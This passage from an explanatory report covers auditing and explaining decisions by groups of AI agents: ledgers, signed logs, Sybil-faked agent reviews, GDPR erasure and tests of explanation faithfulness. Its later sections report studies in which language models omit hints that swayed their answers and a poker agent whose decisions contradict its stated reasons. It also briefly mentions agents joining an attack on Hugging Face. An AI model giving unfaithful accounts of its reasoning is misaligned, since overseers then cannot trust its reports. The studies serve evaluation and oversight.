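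An agent can save more space by combining many entries into one hash. Li (2025), in *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native*, proposes doing this with a Merkle tree, which hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. For the street's twenty bookings, the ledger would store only that final hash. To prove that its booking was among the twenty, a household would show the booking and at most five hashes from the tree. Li also wants agents to publish a hash of the policy they promise to follow, so that an auditor can later compare their actions with that policy. The proposal is a blueprint, without test results.

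Details kept off the ledger can be lost, because a hash can show that a file is unchanged but cannot recreate a deleted one. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers the first 10,000 agents registered under the ERC-8004 standard. The agents' identities are on the ledger, but their descriptions are stored separately, and the researchers could retrieve and read only some of them. The parties therefore also need to agree on who stores the details and for how long.

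### What happened on live ledgers

ERC-8004 gives agents an identity on a public ledger and lets others post reviews of them. It started on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and spread to two other ledgers, BNB Smart Chain and Base, within days. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on all three ledgers up to 13 May.

| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
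|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

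Most of the registrations were placeholders, and most of the reviewers appeared to be part of Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. ERC-8004 forbids owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can cheaply open another account. The scores were also hard to compare, because reviewers could rate anything on any scale, and a single review could shift an agent's overall score. Few reviews included evidence that the reviewer had ever used the agent.

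The researchers inferred the fake reviewers from patterns of behaviour, so their percentages are estimates. Even if they are somewhat too high, the results are evidence against the idea that reputation on an open ledger can make up for a weak explanation. A firefighting centre that relied on these reputation scores could send its drones to a fire that did not exist.

The ledgers preserved the reviews as intended, including the fake ones, so outsiders could measure the abuse. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) concludes that ledgers make specific claims auditable but do not remove the need for trust. For example, anyone claiming that one agent paid another can cite the recorded transaction.

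One defence is to accept reviews only with proof of payment, although cheats could pay themselves. A stronger one is to link every agent to a verified person or company and count all of that party's reviews as one. The Australian report recommends such links, but notes that in open environments nobody may have the authority to issue identities. Fixing the reputation system may therefore require the sort of trusted party that the ledger was supposed to replace. On the street, verifying identities would be simple because the grid company already knows which households are connected to the transformer.

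Evidence from robot swarms would be more relevant to physical systems. Calvaresi and colleagues cite a proposal by Ferrer (2018) for using blockchains in robot swarms, but they did not test a swarm themselves. They recommend simulation because restrictions on flying drones in cities and the cost of field trials make real tests difficult.

### Delay, cost and control

Ledgers are slow because their members have to agree on each block. Li describes them as too slow and costly for real-time systems unless agents record only selected events or combine events into batches. Moving calculations off the ledger also helps. *SoK* (2026), a survey of trust systems on ledgers by Jiang, Deng and colleagues, describes a system that searched for chains of credentials on Ethereum, which was expensive. A later version searched off the ledger and used the ledger only to check the result, which cost much less.

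A delay of a few minutes would not matter for a nightly charging record, but cars at a junction cannot wait for a vote. They would have to act first and record their actions afterwards. The delay can also affect the agents' behaviour. If the street's agents chose their slots from a ledger that added one block a night, they would again be relying on day-old counts and would herd as before.

Control can also become concentrated. If the software company ran all four copies of the street's ledger, it could rewrite them together, and the ledger would offer no more protection than the company's own log. Even with independent members, someone has to decide who may join and when to change the software. Lo, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Distributed Trust Through the Lens of Software Architecture* that this requires a layer of governance above the procedure for agreeing on blocks. Reputation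 can concentrate control too. Jiang and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a high reputation attracts trust, which raises it further. Systems can weaken this loop by also considering an agent's direct dealings with the party judging it.

The members can reduce these risks by choosing parties with different interests and writing down how they will make changes. They still have to trust people, but they can avoid relying on any single person.

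### The right to erasure

A charging record can reveal when people are at home. EU data protection law gives them rights to have such data corrected or erased, but a ledger is designed to prevent anyone from altering or removing entries unnoticed.

In the final version of its guidelines, adopted on 7 July 2026, the EDPB strongly discourages storing personal data on a ledger as plain text. It describes ways to keep the data elsewhere and put only a cryptographic value on the ledger. An ordinary hash would be too weak for the street, because twenty households and four slots allow only eighty possible bookings a night, and a neighbour could hash all eighty and see which ones matched. The hash therefore has to include a secret random number. The household could later prove what it had booked by revealing the booking and the number, but a neighbour could learn nothing useful from the hash alone.

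To erase a booking, the company would delete both the booking and the secret number. The hash would stay on the ledger, but nobody could practically connect it to a slot. Other data might still identify the household. The EDPB warns that the public keys on a ledger can count as personal data too.

This approach resembles the EDPB's answer. In its draft guidelines of April 2025, the EDPB accepted that deletion might be impracticable, but required that it then be possible to anonymise the data, according to PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines*. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports that the final version changed very little and that the EDPB does not accept technical difficulty as an excuse for breaking the law.

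Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected in their response that the draft guidelines ignored how blockchains work, since complying with an erasure request might mean deleting an entire chain. This is a serious problem for a ledger that already contains personal data, but less so for a new one, whose designers can keep such data out.

The EDPB also advises organisations to favour permissioned ledgers, because they make it clearer who is responsible for the data. An organisation that wants another kind of ledger needs well-justified and documented reasons. The guidelines do not prohibit public blockchains, although some respondents complained that they "ban" them.

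Erasure also limits later explanations. If a driver complains after the company has deleted the bookings, the hashes will not show who got the early slots. The company could keep the details until the deadline for complaints, then delete them. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends similar limits for agents' records in general, along with removing sensitive content or keeping only a summary.

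### When a signed log is enough

Linked hashes are useful without a distributed ledger. *KYA* (2026) describes a log of 20 to 30 entries for a single loan application. One entry records a check against a sanctions list. If someone changes that entry to hide a match, its hash no longer agrees with the one stored in the next entry, and the software reports tampering.

However, this log uses the same secret key to create and check its hashes, so anyone who can verify the log can also forge a new one. *KYA* leaves protection against this to future work. Digital signatures solve part of the problem, because outsiders can check them but can't produce them. But the company that owns the log could still rewrite it and sign it again.

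An outside auditor can prevent this without keeping a full copy. Each night, the software company would send the auditor the log's latest hash. In the simplified example, the auditor would have 39 on file for day 4, so it could detect a rewritten log ending in 12. Residents should also be able to see the auditor's hash, in case the company shows them a different log. Each agent could keep a signed receipt for its booking to reveal missing entries. None of this requires new technology. *AUDITA* (2026), which covers auditing harm caused by groups of agents, cites research on secure logs from as early as 1999.

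A ledger would not expose a false reason, and neither would the auditor unless they also examined the agents and their inputs. The auditor could also be careless or take the company's side. A ledger is worth the extra resources it requires mainly when the parties cannot agree on an auditor, or when they want a smart contract to enforce a rule that none of them can change alone.

| Situation | Record that is probably enough |
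|---|---|
| One organisation runs all the agents, and only its own staff use the record | An ordinary log with a shared case number |
| One organisation runs all the agents, but outsiders may dispute its record | A signed log, with its hashes held by an outside auditor |
| Several organisations accept the same auditor | A signed log from each, joined by the auditor |
| Several known organisations cannot agree on an auditor | A permissioned ledger |
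| Strangers deal with one another and accept no common authority | An open ledger for payments and identities, with little weight on reputation scores |

Organisations can also check one another's actions without learning the reasons for them. In *JustAct* (2025), an agent that wants to use another organisation's data has to cite the statements and the agreement that permit this use. Every observer can apply the same test and reach the same verdict. An auditor could therefore establish whether the agent was allowed to act, but not why it chose to.

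For the original street, where one company runs all the agents, a signed log that the regulator audits would probably be enough. It should record each booking, the version of the rule the agent used and the slot counts the agent received. Without the rule and the counts, even a perfectly protected log would show only that twenty cars charged in slot 4, and an investigator would have to guess why.

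## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

An explanation can be wrong even if it is based on a complete and protected record of the bookings. Woodgate and colleagues call an explanation useful if it is truthful and improves the listener's inferences about the system. Four tests can check whether an explanation of a collective decision meets that standard.

| Test | What to do | Sign of failure |
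|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Change the cited cause in a replay or simulation | The outcome stays the same |
| Prediction | Ask people to forecast the system's behaviour with and without the explanation | Their forecasts are no better with it |
| Agreement between levels | Put the accounts of all the agents together | They do not add up to the account of the whole system, or they contradict it |
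| Reliance | Watch when people follow the system and when they override it | They follow it more often even when it is wrong |

The explanation to test is the engineer's: "All twenty agents saw the same day-old slot counts and booked the emptiest slot, so all twenty cars charged in slot 4."

### Faithfulness

An investigator can replay day 1 with two of the day 0 counts swapped, so that slot 3 appears to hold two cars and slot 4 appears to hold four. If the engineer is right, all twenty cars should charge in slot 3, and under the agents' rule they do. This test is more demanding than withholding the counts, because the explanation has to predict where the overload will move, not just whether it will happen.

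Suppose the software company instead says that the night was cold and the batteries needed more energy. The investigator replays the night with mild weather, and all twenty cars still charge in slot 4. The explanation therefore fails, even if the night was cold.

To test an explanation, the investigator has to change the whole cause it cites. Hiding the counts from one agent would still leave eleven cars over the limit, but that would not refute an explanation about counts that all twenty agents received. As with any replay, the investigator should first repeat the original run unchanged.

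Comparing explanations can expose some failures without a replay. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) suggests looking for two situations in which the system behaved differently but the explanation cites only things that were the same in both. For example, a driver's needs were the same on day 1 and day 2, but the agent booked different slots. If the driver is told "Your agent chose the best slot for your needs" on both days, the explanation fails this check.

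An explanation can pass this test and still be incomplete. "The overload happened because the company published slot counts" would pass, but it leaves out the agents' rule, so a reader might conclude that publishing counts always causes trouble.

### Prediction

The prediction test can reveal such gaps. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, score an explanation by how much it improves someone's forecasts:

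Normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a resident gets four out of ten forecasts about the street right without the engineer's explanation and seven right with it. The gain is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5, so the explanation removed half of the resident's mistakes. A gain of zero means the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means it misled the resident.

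The result depends on the questions. "Will the transformer overload tomorrow?" is a poor question because anyone who has watched it for four days will answer yes. A better question is which slot will be fullest tomorrow if the slots hold 3, 7, 5 and 5 cars today. A resident without the explanation might choose slot 2 because it is the busiest today, while a resident who has the explanation can work out that all twenty cars will go to slot 1.

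Wrong answers show what the explanation is missing. For example, if residents cannot predict what will happen after a night with five cars in each slot, the engineer should mention that ties go to the earliest slot.

### Agreement between levels

Each driver could receive a true account of their own agent's choice on day 1, comparing slot 4 with the alternatives and assuming the other cars stay where they were.

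| Slot on day 0 | Agents | True account of each agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | In slot 4, your car would share with two others instead of seven |
| 2 | 6 | In slot 4, your car would share with two others instead of five |
| 3 | 4 | In slot 4, your car would share with two others instead of three |
| 4 | 2 | In slot 4, your car would share with one other, and any other slot would be more crowded |

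Every account is true and gives the agent's real reason. Yet together they suggest that everyone charged in a quiet slot, when all twenty cars charged in slot 4. Someone could find the overload by adding up the bookings, but it would look like a coincidence. The accounts omit that all the agents had the same figures and followed the same rule, so they give no reason to expect another overload.

The fix is to change each account slightly so that it says, "Your agent books whichever slot the published counts show as emptiest". Anyone who read all twenty accounts could then see that the agents would always choose the same slot. The investigator can also check this by programming twenty simulated agents to follow their accounts and running them together.

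A system-level explanation should also match the logs of individual agents. For example, the explanation that "all twenty agents switched to slot 4" contradicts the logs of the two agents that were already there.

A correct total is not enough to pass this test. For example, estimated Shapley values add up to the full overload even when the individual shares are inaccurate.

### Reliance

An explanation should help a driver decide when to follow the charging agent and when to override it. On the original street, the agent makes a bad choice every night from day 1 to day 4, so a driver who distrusts all software would appear to have good judgement. A fair test must also include some nights when the agent makes a good choice.

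The investigator could simulate ten nights when only this driver's agent receives the counts, so moving to the emptiest slot saves money, and ten when all twenty agents receive them. Each night, the driver sees the agent's booking and either accepts or overrides it. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Explanation | Good bookings accepted | Bad bookings accepted | Right decisions out of 20 |
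|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 |
| "Your agent selected the optimal slot" | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 |
| "Your agent picked the emptiest slot", plus how many other agents have the same counts | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 17 |

The vague message makes the driver accept 50% more bookings but doesn't improve the driver's decisions. A company that measured only acceptance would consider the message a success.

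This version tests one driver at a time. The grid company should also test what happens when all twenty drivers read the explanation and can override their agents on the same night.

### Why satisfaction ratings are weak evidence

Whether people like an explanation is a poor test of whether it is true or useful, although it is much easier to measure. A driver who rates an explanation usually does not know what caused the booking, so a false explanation can score as well as a true one. People also tend to rate an explanation straight after reading it, before they have had to use it.

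Explanations can make people more confident in their predictions of a model's behaviour without making those predictions much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions and asked them to predict its answers to related questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new question.

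Ratings can also fail to reflect a real improvement. This happened with most of the ratings in the first user study of Hasse diagrams, and with the judge's preference scores when AXIS gave GPT-4.1 a simulator.

Language models are cheaper than human participants, but using them can exaggerate how much explanations help. In Hong and Roth's wider tests, explanations raised the accuracy of a strong model by about 15 percentage points and that of a weaker one by about 31. People gained two points, though part of the difference may be because the models could decline to guess. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

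It is unclear how often researchers test self-explaining systems with people, because Beyer and colleagues do not count the user studies in their review. They report that many authors preferred automatic scores because user studies take time and money. Of the 105 papers reviewed, 22 left evaluation, or more thorough evaluation, to future work. Only 24 described systems that met the review's definition of self-explaining, which requires a system to generate explanations of its own behaviour as it runs. None of these systems had been evaluated for robustness, for example by checking whether a small change in the input produces a very different explanation.

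When researchers involve people, they typically have participants do a task with and without explanations. Some then ask participants whether the explanations helped, while others measure performance, such as the time or number of clicks the task took. Only performance measurements can show that an explanation improved what people did.

### A scoresheet for explainable systems

The scoresheet by Winikoff and colleagues helps a buyer or regulator find out which explanations a system offers before testing any of them. It has no overall mark. The person filling it in first identifies who needs explanations, what they need them for and what could go wrong, then records four kinds of information:

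- **Access:** whether the source code, training data, developers and trusted experts in the field are available.
- **Veracity:** how reliable the explanations are, and what the developers have done to ensure this.
- **Global explanations:** whether there is an adequate description of how the system works and how well, including its risks and limitations.
- **Local explanations:** whether explanations of particular decisions suit different people, allow follow-up questions, and indicate how confident the system was and how far the explanation generalises. This part also covers the concepts they use, such as goals or beliefs, whether they answer questions such as "Why not?" and "What if?", and whether people have to write them by hand.

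Winikoff and colleagues filled in the sheet for six systems. ChatGPT, which recommended activities for a city visit, offered many types of explanation, but the team found no information on whether these reflected the real reasons for its recommendations. By contrast, a service robot's planner kept a reliable log of what it did and why, but developers had to turn the log into explanations.

They also scored explanations of the centrally controlled robot teams that Boggess, Kraus and Feng studied in 2022. Those explanations counted as reliable because they came directly from the model that produced the behaviour. A decentralised system has no such model of the whole, so explanations of the street would score much lower than explanations of any one of its agents.

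| Question | One charging agent | The whole street |
|---|---|---|
| Are the code and developers available? | Yes, to the software company | Only if the software company and the grid company cooperate |
| How reliable are the explanations? | Highly reliable if they come from the agent's log | Unknown until someone joins the records and tests the explanation |
| Is there a description of how it works? | Yes, a single rule | Only if someone has described how the agents affect one another |
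| Is there a description of how well it works? | Yes, when it acts alone | Only if someone has tested many agents on one transformer |
| Can it answer "Why?" | Yes, from its log | Only from the combined records |
| Can it answer "What if?" | Yes, by applying the rule to other counts | Only by simulating all twenty agents |

The software company could truthfully tick almost every box for each agent even if nobody could explain the overload. For a taxi system with three differently built modules, Winikoff and colleagues suggest either adding notes to a single sheet or filling in one sheet per module, perhaps with another for the whole system. The whole-system sheet is the important one for the street.

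The scoresheet has no question about whether the agents' explanations agree with one another, or whether anyone has checked that people make better predictions and decisions with them. A buyer would need to add both questions. Only its creators have used the scoresheet to date, so it is unclear whether two people would fill it in the same way.

### Do language models give their real reasons?

If the charging agents were language models, an investigator could ask each one why it booked slot 4. Researchers have tested whether such answers are true, often by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

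In a 2025 experiment of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, in 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these cases in which a model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale).

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. A user who reads only the answer may therefore miss a reason that appears in the working notes. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

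*Position* (2026) describes a more general test that does not require a planted hint. It applies the faithfulness test to a model's own stated reasoning. The researcher changes the factors given as decisive in that reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies.

Mayne and colleagues used the prediction test and got more encouraging results. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, then had five other models predict each model's answer about a slightly different patient. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, depending on which model was explaining itself. A model's explanation of its own answer also helped by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer.

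However, between about 6% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that produce their answers, and that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage for self-explanations, which is some evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But an explanation can improve predictions without describing how the model reached its answer. Such an explanation might be enough for an operator who wants to prevent another overload, but not for someone trying to establish who was at fault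 for one that has already happened.

A model's reasoning needs to be replayed as well as read, because even careful reading can miss which steps affect the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small models from each step of their written reasoning, usually 50 times per step, to see how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model suggested in two almost identical steps that it might have made a mistake. The first step made no difference, while the second raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but missed much of what the restarts revealed.

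### Stated reasons when agents interact

Poker is closer to the charging problem, because each player's result depends on what the others do. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separates two questions: whether an agent does what it has decided, and whether that decision follows from its reasons. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its decision on a clearly labelled line, its action contradicted the decision only 0.7% of the time. When a program had to find the decision in the agent's ordinary text, the apparent rate was 26.4%, mostly because the program picked out options the agent had mentioned but not chosen.

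The step from reasons to decision was less reliable. In 218 of 1,928 decisions, the agent stated the correct rule and plausible figures, then made a decision that did not follow from them. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed only 16.7% to justify staying in. It restated a rule that required a raise, but only matched the existing bet. All but one of the 218 decisions were more cautious than the rule required. In a separate run, instructing the agent to apply the rule mechanically reduced such decisions from 13.9% to 6.8% of the total.

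Explanations may also get worse as a situation becomes more complex. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the reasons agents gave for their bets in a card game mostly fitted the bets and the odds before any shared cards appeared. After that, contradictions and omissions became much more common. Comparing the reasons with the bets and odds can catch an explanation that does not fit the game, but it cannot show what caused the bet.

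Another part of the experiment did test causes. Each agent kept a profile of its opponents, and the researchers changed one trait at a time, such as how aggressive an opponent seemed. About a quarter of decisions changed, nearly always in the expected direction. The profiles therefore affected play, even though the agents' explanations were often unreliable.

### Building an explanation from agents' own reports

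Suppose twenty language-model agents all book slot 4 because of the published counts, and a program combines their stated reasons into one explanation. If each agent mentions the counts 90% of the time, about eighteen reports will include them and the common cause will be obvious. If each mentions them 40% of the time, only about eight reports will include them. If the other twelve cite their drivers' schedules and the program keeps only the most common reason, it will wrongly report that twenty households happened to need the same slot.

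Those percentages are close to the highest and lowest in Young's experiment, but they come from exam questions, so the rates for charging agents could be quite different. Asking more agents might not help, because agents built on the same model may leave out the same reason. The same caution applies to METR's figures on why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, because they rely on the reasoning the agents wrote down.

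A safer design records each agent's inputs and actions outside the model and has the agent state its decision in a fixed format that software can check. Investigators can then treat the agents' reasons as suggestions about what to test. If twelve agents cite schedules, an investigator can change the schedules in a replay and see whether the bookings change, then do the same with the counts. The report can still include untested reasons if it labels them as the agents' own accounts.
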